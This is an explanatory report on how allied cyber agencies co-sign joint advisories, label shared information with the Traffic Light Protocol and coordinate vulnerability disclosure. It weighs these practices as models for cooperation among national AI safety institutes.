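# Joint technical advisories among allied cyber agencies as a model for coordination among AI safety institutes

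## The agencies, the AI safety institutes and the rules for sharing information

Allied governments have worked together on cyber security for decades, and much of that work is routine. Their agencies draft warnings together, tell each other about software flaws before the public learns of them, and accept the results of each other's security tests. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The institutes now want to cooperate in similar ways but have had far less practice.

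An advisory is a public notice in which an agency describes a threat or a flaw and tells organisations how to protect themselves. A joint advisory is a single text signed by several agencies, usually from more than one country. A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. A certificate is an official statement that a product has passed a laboratory's tests against published security requirements. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network without human help.

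### The cyber agencies

Joint advisories from the English-speaking allies usually come from some combination of seven agencies, three of them American. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian federal networks and advises the companies that run power, water and transport. It can also order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw by a set date. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigates computer crime and does domestic intelligence work. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, is responsible for foreign signals intelligence (the interception of other countries' communications) and cyber security (NSA, 2026).

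In the other four countries the cyber agency is a branch of the signals intelligence service:

- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ.
- The Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate and signs documents as "ASD's ACSC".
- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment.
- New Zealand's centre, also named the NCSC, is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau.

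Of the seven, then, only CISA sits wholly outside the intelligence services.

The five countries form the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that grew out of a 1946 agreement between the UK and the US to share intercepted communications. Because of this partnership, an analyst at the Canadian Centre who doubts a line in a British draft can discuss it with security-cleared colleagues over classified systems, under long-standing rules for handling each other's secrets. The discussion of the evidence can stay classified even though the final advisory is unclassified. Outside government networks the advisory is not binding, so a hospital or a software company can ignore it.

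### The AI safety institutes

The institutes look different on paper. Ten governments or government-level bodies belong to the international network that links them.

| Member | Body | Parent | Powers, and size where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Advice and testing |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Research and testing; C$50 million over five years at its launch |
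| European Union | European AI Office | European Commission | Under the EU's AI Act the Commission can demand information, test general-purpose models and fine their makers; more than 125 staff in 2025 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Links existing public bodies, among them the national cyber agency; no powers of its own |
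| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Guidance and testing methods |
| Kenya | A government office; no dedicated institute when the network began | The ministry for digital affairs | Policy work |
| Republic of Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | A state electronics research institute, under the science ministry | Research and testing |
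| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Research and testing |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests models by agreement with companies; £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | Tests models by voluntary agreement; $10 million a year |

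Most of the AI safety institutes are science or standards bodies that answer to ministries for industry, science or digital affairs. Unlike spy agencies, they have no shared classified network and no long-standing treaty on how to handle each other's secrets. The European Commission has the clearest legal authority over developers. Elsewhere, institutes generally depend on a developer's consent to see an unreleased model.

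The British institute is the larger of the two that do most of the testing of American models. Its funding and staff numbers come from the AI Security Institute's *About* page, which also lists access to leading models before their release. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from ADS, the British defence and aerospace trade body. When it was renamed, the institute also gained a partnership with the defence ministry's science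 laboratory and a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

The American institute has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. It became CAISSI after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in federal usage. The White House announced the order the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and it exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Foreign partners can therefore read "SI" in an American draft as "AI".

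NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and looks for backdoors in those of adversaries. It represents US interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An allied institute that sends CAISSI a draft is therefore dealing with both an evaluator and an advocate for US interests. Cyber agencies also serve national interests, but opposing a partner's regulations is not normally part of their job.

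CAISSI is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

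The AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The first claim is probably too strong. NIST's news list has an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in mid-August, and guidance, at least, has continued to appear. In October, CAISSI, the NSA, CISA and others published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from 24 November, asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much AI help improves what a person can do.

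Both institutes have some links to their own countries' security services. The UK's AI Security Institute says some of its posts require national security vetting, up to the level that usually requires ten years' residence in the UK. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in late 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. In the US, a taskforce led by CAISI on the national security risks of AI included people from more than ten agencies by May 2026, among them the NSA. These links help testers talk to agencies within their own government, but do not by themselves let a British tester talk to a Korean one.

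### The Network

The institutes' common forum is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It goes back to the AI Seoul Summit, where governments released a Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. The network's ten members founded it on 21 November 2024 at a meeting in San Francisco hosted by the US Commerce and State Departments.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four areas of work: advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, building common practices for testing, finding shared ways to interpret test results, and including countries at all levels of development. The wording seems deliberately loose. Each of the four items begins "We plan", and members are to share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", so an institute can withhold a result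 without breaking a commitment.

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, first reported the change, citing a draft document that used the word "re-focus". The UK government confirmed it the next day in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and added that the UK would serve as Network Coordinator. By then the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names. The Network met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists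 the same ten members as before the name change.

Australia, Canada, the UK and the US belong to both the Five Eyes and the Network. New Zealand belongs only to the Five Eyes. Six of the Network's ten members, including the European Union and Kenya, are outside the Five Eyes, so an arrangement that relied on Five Eyes channels would exclude most of the Network.

So far, the members' own agreement covers evaluation methods. After San Diego, they agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They could not settle how much to disclose. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that openness about methods can also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

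### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cyber security teams handle part of that problem with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how far a recipient may share a piece of information. A British government body, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, created it in 1999. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association of teams that respond to cyber-attacks, began to unify the rules in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The current version dates from August 2022. Kopriva (2022), in *TLP 2.0 is here*, explains that the protocol is needed because organisations classify information under different and often incompatible schemes, which makes it slow to share anything sensitive with an outsider.

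There are four labels.

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients and nobody else. An agency might use it to tell five people in a meeting which company an intruder is inside at that moment; none of the five may repeat it to a colleague who missed the meeting.
- **TLP:AMBER** allows recipients to pass the information to people who need it within their own organisation and among its clients. A firm that runs computers for fifty hospitals could warn those hospitals about the internet addresses an attacker is using. A stricter form, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, would keep the warning among the firm's own staff.
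- **TLP:GREEN** allows circulation within a community but not on public channels. Security teams at rival banks might describe a new kind of fraudulent email to each other on a closed mailing list.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit. A published joint advisory is the usual example.

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the label on an email belongs in the subject line and directly before the information it covers. The source must make sure that recipients understand the rules, and may add restrictions. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must first get the source's explicit permission.

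TLP has limits that a government office should know before relying on it. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from the Spanish national cyber security institute INCIBE, points out that it covers sensitive but unclassified material. It contains no rules on encryption or storage. HKCERT's *New Traffic Light Protocol standard released after five years* quotes FIRST as saying that the labels have no bearing on freedom of information laws, so a public body may have to release a document that its partner marked AMBER. The only penalty for a breach is that the source will probably stop sharing information. But the protocol requires no security clearance or treaty, so an office in Nairobi can use it on the same terms as the NSA.

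That makes TLP one of the easier things to borrow. Joint advisories, early warning of vulnerabilities and the acceptance of foreign certificates are harder to borrow because they also require trust between particular agencies, cooperation from companies and some agreement about what a test result means. Which of these methods would be useful to the AI safety institutes, and under what conditions?

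## How to write and co-sign a joint security advisory

The cyber agencies publish very little about how they make their joint advisories. A lead agency drafts the text and collects comments and approvals. The others then co-sign, or "co-seal", by adding their names and seals. Most of what outsiders know about the steps in between comes from officials' talks and interviews, and from comparing different agencies' announcement pages for the same document.

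On 1 September 2020, agencies from all the Five Eyes countries released an early and simple joint advisory, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*. It is a guide for organisations that have found an intruder in their network. In CISA's *Cybersecurity Officials from U.S., U.K., Australia, Canada and New Zealand* (2020), Christopher Krebs, then the agency's director, called it "the first of its kind" for CISA since its founding in 2018. The guide lists mistakes that victims often make. Cleaning infected machines too early may alert the intruder, who then changes tactics. Blocking the intruder's servers stops defenders from watching what the intruder does next, and resetting passwords achieves little if the intruder has several stolen accounts. The agencies named no country and the advice applies to any attacker, so five governments could sign it without agreeing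 on much more than good practice.

### Choosing a subject and a lead agency

Agencies tend to write an alert when their own intelligence and that of private companies show state hackers or ransomware gangs actively exploiting a weakness, according to SC Media's *Joint alerts are the flip side of persistent engagement strategy*, which covers conference remarks by Rob Joyce, a former NSA cyber security director. Sometimes they write guidance to clear up confusion. Joyce said that agencies wrote a guide to securing VPNs, the encrypted connections that remote workers use, partly because there was already so much advice online and people needed clear criteria.

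No agency seems to have published a threshold for when an incident warrants an advisory. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) counts 17 CISA reports from 2024, 14 of which described real attacks. The UK's NCSC handled 430 incidents in the year to August 2024. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different countries and slightly different periods, but most incidents clearly never lead to an advisory, and outsiders can't see why a particular one does.

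How the agencies choose a lead is also unclear. Presumably the agency with the best evidence, or the one that cares most about the subject, offers to write the advisory. The agencies can also divide the work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes publish series to sound alarm on cyber security threats* describes four publications on edge devices, the routers, firewalls and VPN equipment at the boundary of a network. Australia wrote one guide for executives and another for practitioners, the UK wrote specifications for manufacturers, and Canada wrote an overview for managers. This was the first time the Canadian Centre had written guidance that its Five Eyes partners jointly endorsed. Canada had been co-signing since at least 2020, so an agency can be a regular signatory for years before it leads.

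### Drafting, with or without companies

The lead has to keep the draft short enough to use. "We can write 50 pages easily," Joyce said at the same conference; reducing the material to a few actions is much harder. A long draft also gives each partner more sentences to object to.

The lead must also decide whether to involve companies, which own most of the networks under attack and often see an intrusion first. CISA involves them through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry, whose work includes "joint enrichment and development" of advisories, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*. The NSA has a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which Joyce describes in *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce*, the transcript of a 2023 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The NSA used to pass information to companies through intermediaries,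 but now it pairs one of its analysts with one from the company. The NSA analyst might describe a Russian technique, and the company analyst can look for it across the company's network and report related activity that the NSA would never have seen. By 2023 the center was working with about 300 companies, all of them volunteers.

Working with companies has drawbacks that Joyce said little about. A company that contributes gets early knowledge and some publicity, and it may sell the product that the advisory recommends. A lead agency can avoid some of these problems by letting the company publish instead. Joyce described cases in which a company worked privately with the NSA and then published its own findings, after which the rest of the industry joined in. This is probably quicker than a joint advisory, but no government puts its name on the warning.

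### Removing the secrets

Much of the evidence behind an advisory may be classified. Joyce explained that giving a company the classified version seldom helps because, even if one person there has a security clearance, the people who would have to act on the information usually do not. He said that "what we know is not nearly as secret as how we know it," so the NSA separates the content of its intelligence from its source.

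Suppose an agency reads a ransomware gang's messages and learns which model of firewall the gang is breaking into. Without mentioning the messages, the advisory can name the firewall, describe the traces the gang leaves and explain how to fix the vulnerability. In Marketplace's *How the NSA and private sector are working together on cybersecurity* (2022), Joyce makes the same distinction about ransomware, describing how the NSA helped both to warn businesses, usually through the FBI, and to write defensive guidance.

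In classified exchanges, according to Joyce, companies most value learning why one threat out of thousands deserves their attention. A public version can include internet addresses and samples of malicious software, but it often has to leave out the evidence that would make a busy reader care. Publishing very precise details is also risky. If only one intercepted conversation mentioned a particular server, an attacker who saw its address published could work out which conversation had been overheard.

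In 2023, Joyce called the work of turning secrets into usable warnings "a pretty manual process". He didn't say who makes the final decision to release a given fact, or what happens when it came from another country's intelligence service. Under the usual rules for shared intelligence, the originating service would have to agree to the release, so a lead agency that relies on partners' secrets should expect to wait for several of these decisions.

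### Settling the wording and getting clearance

The lead then circulates the draft to its partners. There is no public account of how long they have to comment, how many rounds of comments there are or what the lead does when two partners disagree. The hardest disagreements are probably about blame. An agency can check a description of a hacking method against its own records fairly quickly. If the draft also says that a foreign government is responsible, the agency needs to decide how sure it is, and its ministers need to decide whether to blame that government publicly.

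New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, makes its own technical judgement about who carried out an attack, according to *GCSB's role in supporting national security decision making*, a lecture by its then head (Hampton, 2020). Its analysts use data from the agency's sensors, evidence from victims, and reports from companies and foreign partners. They look at how the intruder got in and what the intruder took, then search for links to known groups. Their confidence depends on how many links they find and how strong, varied and reliable those links are.

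The judgement then goes to the government, which also takes advice from the foreign ministry and the cyber policy office in the prime minister's department. Ministers weigh factors such as the scale of the attack and its effect on New Zealand, and decide independently of the country's partners. In the two years before the lecture, New Zealand publicly blamed a state for five campaigns, although the GCSB often reached such conclusions in private. If every co-signing country has a similar procedure, a draft that names a state needs a political decision in each country. The technical agencies can probably handle a methods-only draft themselves.

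Diplomatic concerns can also discourage governments from naming the state behind an attack. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, says in its *Russia Report* that as late as 2010 it was asked "on diplomatic grounds" to delete a mention of Russia as a perpetrator of cyber-attacks. It refused. Britain has since become much more willing to name states. The committee thought that governments should always consider doing so when they can trace an attack, but noted that not all countries were keen to call out Russia.

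Waiting for partners can take a long time. Chinese state hackers broke into the networks of two New Zealand parliamentary bodies in 2021, and the government did not disclose this until March 2024. Andrew Clark, by then head of the GCSB, said he had wanted to "link up" with like-minded countries that were also willing to speak out, the NZ Herald reported. He had been in touch with partners since the previous year, and argued that several voices would have more impact than New Zealand's alone. This was a political statement about an old attack, so waiting did not leave a known flaw unfixed. The same delay would be indefensible for an advisory about a flaw that hackers are currently exploiting. In that case, the lead agency can publish the defensive steps first and address blame later.

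### Signing, release and updates

An agency that co-signs an advisory agrees to put its name on the text, but it may not have written any of it or collected any of the evidence. The list of co-signers can be short even when the subject would interest many allies. NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) records an advisory of 26 August 2026 about QTFY, a Chinese hacking group that targets military and critical infrastructure. Only three bodies issued it, all American: the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force, a military unit. Their announcement doesn't explain why no allies signed, but they may have been in a hurry, or the evidence may have been hard to share.

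Partners normally release the document at the same time, allowing for time zones, and each posts it on its own website with its own introduction. The American version of one 2020 advisory came out on 1 September and the Australian version on 2 September (ACSC, 2020).

An advisory can change after release. CERT@VDE (2020), a German response team for industrial companies, lists the 2020 advisory as last revised on 24 September, a little over three weeks after it came out. The public record does not show whether the partners must approve revisions. Approval would hardly matter for fixing a broken link, but if the lead wants to add a country's name or withdraw a recommendation, the revised advisory will still carry the partners' names, so it helps to agree on a rule before the first release.

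### A worked case: China-linked covert networks

NCSC-UK's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), released on 23 April, shows most of these choices. It describes how hackers linked to China changed their methods over several years. They used to obtain their own servers, but the NCSC believes most now send their traffic through large networks of hijacked devices, mainly home and small-office routers but also web cameras and video recorders.

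The attacker connects to an entry point, often a rented server. The traffic then passes through several hijacked devices and exits from one usually in the same region as the target. A hospital in Leeds attacked from China might therefore see only a connection from a household router in Yorkshire. A Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, controlled one such network, Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

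The UK's NCSC led the advisory, with support from its industry partners in the Cyber League. Fifteen other agencies signed: four from the United States, three from Germany, two from the Netherlands, and one each from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Sweden. Half of the ten countries are outside the Five Eyes. So a lead agency can get co-signers from well beyond that partnership for a document about a named state, at least when the text reveals little about its sources.

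The advisory names China carefully. Most of the text refers to "China-nexus" actors, a term broad enough to cover contractors as well as government hackers. It uses "Chinese state-sponsored" for Volt Typhoon, a group that has prepared attacks on critical infrastructure. Some judgements are attributed to a single agency. The NCSC "believes" most China-linked hackers use these networks, and the FBI assessed that Integrity Technology Group was behind the intrusions of another group, Flax Typhoon. Intended or not, this lets a partner with no evidence of its own on either point sign without vouching for those judgements.

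The lead agency has less control over its co-signers' announcements. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on defending against the People's Republic of China-linked covert networks*, "China-nexus" becomes "PRC-linked". The British text also reports "evidence that" Chinese information security companies build and maintain the networks, while the Canadian summary states this as fact. These differences are small, but someone who reads only the Canadian page will be more certain of the companies' role than the British drafters were.

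The central technical problem is "IOC extinction", a term the security company Mandiant used in a May 2024 blog post. An IOC, or indicator of compromise, is a trace that gives an attack away, such as the internet address it came from. Defenders have long shared lists of these addresses and blocked them. But several hacking groups may share one covert network, each group may use several networks, and the operators keep adding new devices as owners repair or discard the old ones. Indicators now "disappear as quickly as they are discovered", according to NCSC-UK's *Executive Summary* (2026). The advisory therefore describes the networks' general structure rather than every known network in detail. The NCSC explains that a detailed description would be out of date at once and of little practical use to most defenders. Leaving it out probably also protected the agencies' sources.

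The advice comes in three levels, depending on an organisation's size and risk.

- Every organisation should find out what equipment it has at the edge of its network and what normally connects to it. For example, would it expect staff to log in from home broadband addresses? It should also subscribe to threat feeds that companies and agencies update continuously, and require a second proof of identity for remote logins.
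- Larger or more exposed organisations should consider allowing only approved addresses to connect, rather than trying to block bad ones. They can check whether a connection's location, time zone and operating system fit the employee it claims to come from, and demand a digital certificate from each machine.
- The largest, or those most at risk, should hunt for suspicious home routers in their traffic and track each covert network as if it were an adversary in its own right.

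All of this takes more work than pasting a list of addresses into a firewall. A small charity can paste the list in minutes, but may have nobody who knows what its normal traffic looks like. The NCSC points smaller organisations to a free toolkit and suggests that they ask their IT or security provider to do the work.

Legal review has shaped the small print. Readers must follow the laws of the UK and the co-signing countries, and mentioning a commercial product does not mean the "co-sealers" endorse it. The information is also exempt from Britain's freedom of information law, which does not apply to GCHQ, the NCSC's parent, anyway. Researchers would therefore have little hope of getting earlier drafts from the British side.

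On release day, the NSA (2026) announced that it had "joined" the British and Australian centres and others, and recommended the advice to defenders of American military systems and defence contractors. ACSC (2026) and NCSC-NZ's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026) are both dated 24 April. The New Zealand version appeared at 9.30 that morning, when it was 22.30 on 23 April in London. The advisory came nearly two years after Mandiant's post, and the NCSC acknowledged that the industry had known about such networks for some time, so the advisory mostly added official authority and organised advice.

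### Counting signatures

In *Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?*, Canbaz, Otal and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the agencies that matter most in this kind of work from the signature lists of joint advisories. They took nine of the 14 joint advisories that CISA issued between November 2024 and August 2025, choosing them for variety of threats and signatories, and drew a tie between each pair of agencies that signed the same advisory. The resulting network had 41 agencies and 442 ties.

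The table below lists its ten most connected agencies. The second column shows how many different agencies each one signed with. The third counts a partner every time the two agencies appear together.

| Agency | Different partners | Partners, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | 40 | 73 |
| FBI (US) | 40 | 73 |
| NSA (US) | 38 | 66 |
| ASD's ACSC (Australia) | 38 | 64 |
| NCSC (UK) | 38 | 64 |
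| BfV, domestic intelligence (Germany) | 32 | 39 |
| Security Intelligence Service (Canada) | 32 | 39 |
| MIVD, military intelligence (Netherlands) | 32 | 39 |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | 29 | 47 |
| NCSC (New Zealand) | 29 | 41 |

Canbaz and colleagues conclude that CISA, the FBI and the NSA anchor the coalition, and that the NSA and the British and Australian centres link other agencies to one another. They warn that losing a few such hubs could fragment the coalition.

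CISA ranks first because of how the documents were chosen. The nine advisories came from CISA's own archive, and CISA and the FBI signed all of them, so both have a tie to every other agency in the data. The study acknowledges that this source favours American agencies and suggests repeating the analysis with other countries' archives. It still argues that the pattern also reflects a real coordinating role, which may be true but cannot be established from these data.

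Counting ties also gives disproportionate weight to documents with many signatories. A document with *n* signatories creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties, so five signatories create 10 ties and 20 create 190. CISA's 73 partner appearances over nine documents imply 82 signatures, or about nine per document. Yet a single advisory with 23 signatories would create 253 ties, more than half of the 442. It would also be enough to produce the study's "core", a group in which every agency has ties to at least 22 others in the group.

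This may explain why the German and Dutch intelligence services rank so high, the result that surprised the researchers most. Those two and Canada's Security Intelligence Service have identical scores, as one would expect if all three had signed the same few long documents. The Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres overtake them when repeats are counted.

The ties also don't show who did the work. The covert networks advisory would produce 120 equal ties under this method, with no sign that the British led it. The study also treats its network as a map of how information travels, although two agencies that never sign together may talk every day. It recommends making the frequency of international co-signing a performance measure, which seems unwise because agencies could meet the target by adding names to documents they would have published anyway. Recording who drafted, who supplied evidence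 and who only signed would be more useful, and a lead agency could do it in one line per partner.

### Do advisories change what defenders do?

Officials think advisories work. Joyce said joint releases about the flaws hackers like to use set them back "just as much" as offensive operations, partly by forcing them to replace their servers. Hampton made a similar argument about exposing an attacker's methods. Neither offered measurements, and the covert networks case gives some reason for doubt, because an attacker with thousands of hijacked routers can easily replace one.

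A good test would compare organisations that received a joint advisory with similar organisations that did not. No such study seems to exist, and one would be hard to do because a public advisory reaches everyone at once. The available research deals with related questions.

One question is whether warnings arrive in time. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala et al., 2026) checked which public sources had published something linked to each of 54 attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024, and to each of 12 serious flaws or warnings that no reported attack followed. Alerts from US-CERT, the American government's alert service, matched 15 of the attacks (27.8%). Where the alert came before or on the day of the attack, the median lead was 32 days. Advisories from the British, German, French and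 Canadian agencies matched six attacks (11.1%), with a median lead of 13 days. Neither source had published anything linked to the 12 cases without a reported attack. Research by security companies matched 42 of the attacks, but also four of the cases without one.

Government alerts were relevant when they appeared, but they appeared for a minority of attacks, and even a timely alert may go unread. The true share of attacks with an alert is probably smaller, because the study left out attacks that had no public signal by the day they happened. It also grouped CISA's joint advisories with the agency's list of exploited flaws, so there is no separate figure for joint advisories.

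The Record reports that organisations fixed flaws on that list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, 3.5 times faster than other flaws. The figure comes from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security problems. The median time to fix a listed flaw was still 174 days, and Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* adds that there was almost no difference for flaws of medium severity. The list may well help, but it includes only flaws that attackers are already using and that have a remedy, so organisations would have reasons to hurry even without it. Federal agencies also have to meet CISA's deadlines.

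Researchers have learned more from direct notices, which tell an organisation about a problem on its own machines. These ought to work better than a public advisory, whose readers must first find out whether it applies to them. In 2023, CISA sent 1,754 warnings to operators of critical infrastructure with devices exposed to ransomware. In 852 cases (49%), the operator then fixed the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline, according to CIO Dive. CISA gave no comparable figure for operators it had not warned.

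The most impressive numbers come from *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), a study of a misconfiguration that lets outsiders change the records that direct traffic to a website. The study included three notification campaigns, one of which went to 168 national response teams, the bodies that handle cyber incidents in each country. Those notices linked to statistics that let each team compare itself with the others. About 2% of the teams replied that the problem was outside their mandate. By the end of the campaigns, owners had fixed 97.96% of the vulnerable domains and 53.59% of the vulnerable servers. Again there was no comparison group, and the campaigns began in 2017, so some of the repairs might have happened anyway. But owners may well take a notice from a national team more seriously than an email from a stranger.

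In an earlier, less encouraging study, Li and colleagues (2016) compared different kinds of notice and found that detailed messages sent straight to an organisation's registered contact raised the repair rate by a statistically significant amount. But most recipients still did nothing, many repairs were only partial, and sending the notice again did not help.

The clearest null result comes from *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), which scanned 129 organisations from the outside in March 2026, emailed a report to 43 of them, and scanned again in November. Organisations that received a report had fixed 23 of 44 serious problems (52%), compared with 19 of 35 (54%) among those that did not. Excluding security certificates that were merely about to expire, the figures were 50% and 47%. The sample is small, and by a rough calculation the study could have missed a true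 difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The paper notes that it tested a single email, with no follow-up and no authority behind it.

The French figures also give reason for caution about CISA's 49%. Without the comparison group, the French 52% would have looked like a success. The flaws, sectors and periods differ too much to compare the two percentages directly, but routine maintenance can evidently produce repair rates of about half.

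A lead agency could find out more with little effort. When it publishes an advisory about a flaw that is visible from the internet, it could scan for exposed organisations, send them all the advisory, and telephone a randomly chosen half. A second scan a month later would show whether the calls made a difference. Every organisation would still receive a warning, so the test would measure only the value of following up. To learn whether foreign signatures matter, the agency could send half of the organisations a covering email that lists every co-signing agency, and the other half an email that names only their own national agency.

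## How to share software vulnerabilities before they are public

Before an agency can give useful advice about a software flaw, someone has to find the flaw, tell the product's maker and usually wait for a fix. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder then publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Publishing sooner would help attackers before customers could do much to protect themselves. The deadline pressures makers that would rather not fix the flaw.

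### One flaw, from discovery to the exploited list

Suppose a researcher in Utrecht finds that one crafted message lets her take over a common office firewall. She first has to find the right person to tell. The firewall's maker should publish a disclosure policy and list its security contact in a file named security.txt on its website, according to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which agencies from four countries wrote together. The policy should include a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Without that promise, she might reasonably worry about anti-hacking laws and keep quiet.

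A researcher who finds a vulnerability sends the software's maker a description and a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw. The maker should answer within two or three business days, through a channel separate from customer support, whose staff might overlook the report or disclose it by accident. The maker's engineers then reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is.

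They trace the fault to a software library that two rival firewall makers also use. The three companies bring in a coordinator, a neutral body that handles contact between the makers and the researcher. CISA does this job in the United States, and national response teams do it elsewhere. CISA runs an online platform where everyone on a case can exchange information and prepare to publish at the same time. An industry can also settle the roles in advance. *Blueprint Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Adoption* (2026), from a US national laboratory, gives makers of electric-vehicle chargers a template that sets out who joins a case involving several companies.

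The flaw also needs a name that all of them can use. CVE, the shared catalogue of publicly known flaws, gives each one a number. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that software makers, open-source projects, coordination centres and research groups can become numbering authorities, each for an agreed set of products. The authority first reserves a number, so the three makers can refer to the flaw in private without describing it. The record counts as published once the authority adds a description and at least one public reference. If the report is mistaken, the record stays in the catalogue, labelled "rejected". CISA sponsors the catalogue and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it. Its reliance on American money has encouraged Europeans to build alternatives.

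Software makers usually give a flaw a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage could follow. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a firewall from the internet would probably score above 9. But the score doesn't indicate whether a particular hospital owns that firewall or whether anyone is attacking it.

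While the makers work on a fix, everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep quiet until a set date, a period called the embargo. Its length is negotiable, but many finders start from a standard offer; Google's Project Zero team normally gives a maker 90 days. Every extra participant makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 2% chance of leaking the secret, a group of five would keep it about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and a group of fifty about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). A long embargo isn't necessarily safer, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently.

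Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers, tested this system in 2017. Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers in June, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed odd changes to the Linux operating system and worked out enough about the flaws to force publication on 3 January. The chipmakers had decided whom to tell in advance, and they left out the US government. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the government's response team before the news broke.

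On release day, the makers publish the fix, the CVE record and an advisory. The agencies warn against a "silent fix", in which a maker repairs the flaw without mentioning it. Customers then have no reason to hurry to install the fix, while an attacker can compare the old and new versions and see what changed. The agencies also want advisories in a machine-readable format called CSAF, so that a hospital's software, for example, could check automatically whether the hospital owns the affected product. *From Chaos to Consistency* (Wunder, Aurich and Benenson, 2024), which surveyed 197 people about how they handle advisories, found that few organisations used the format.

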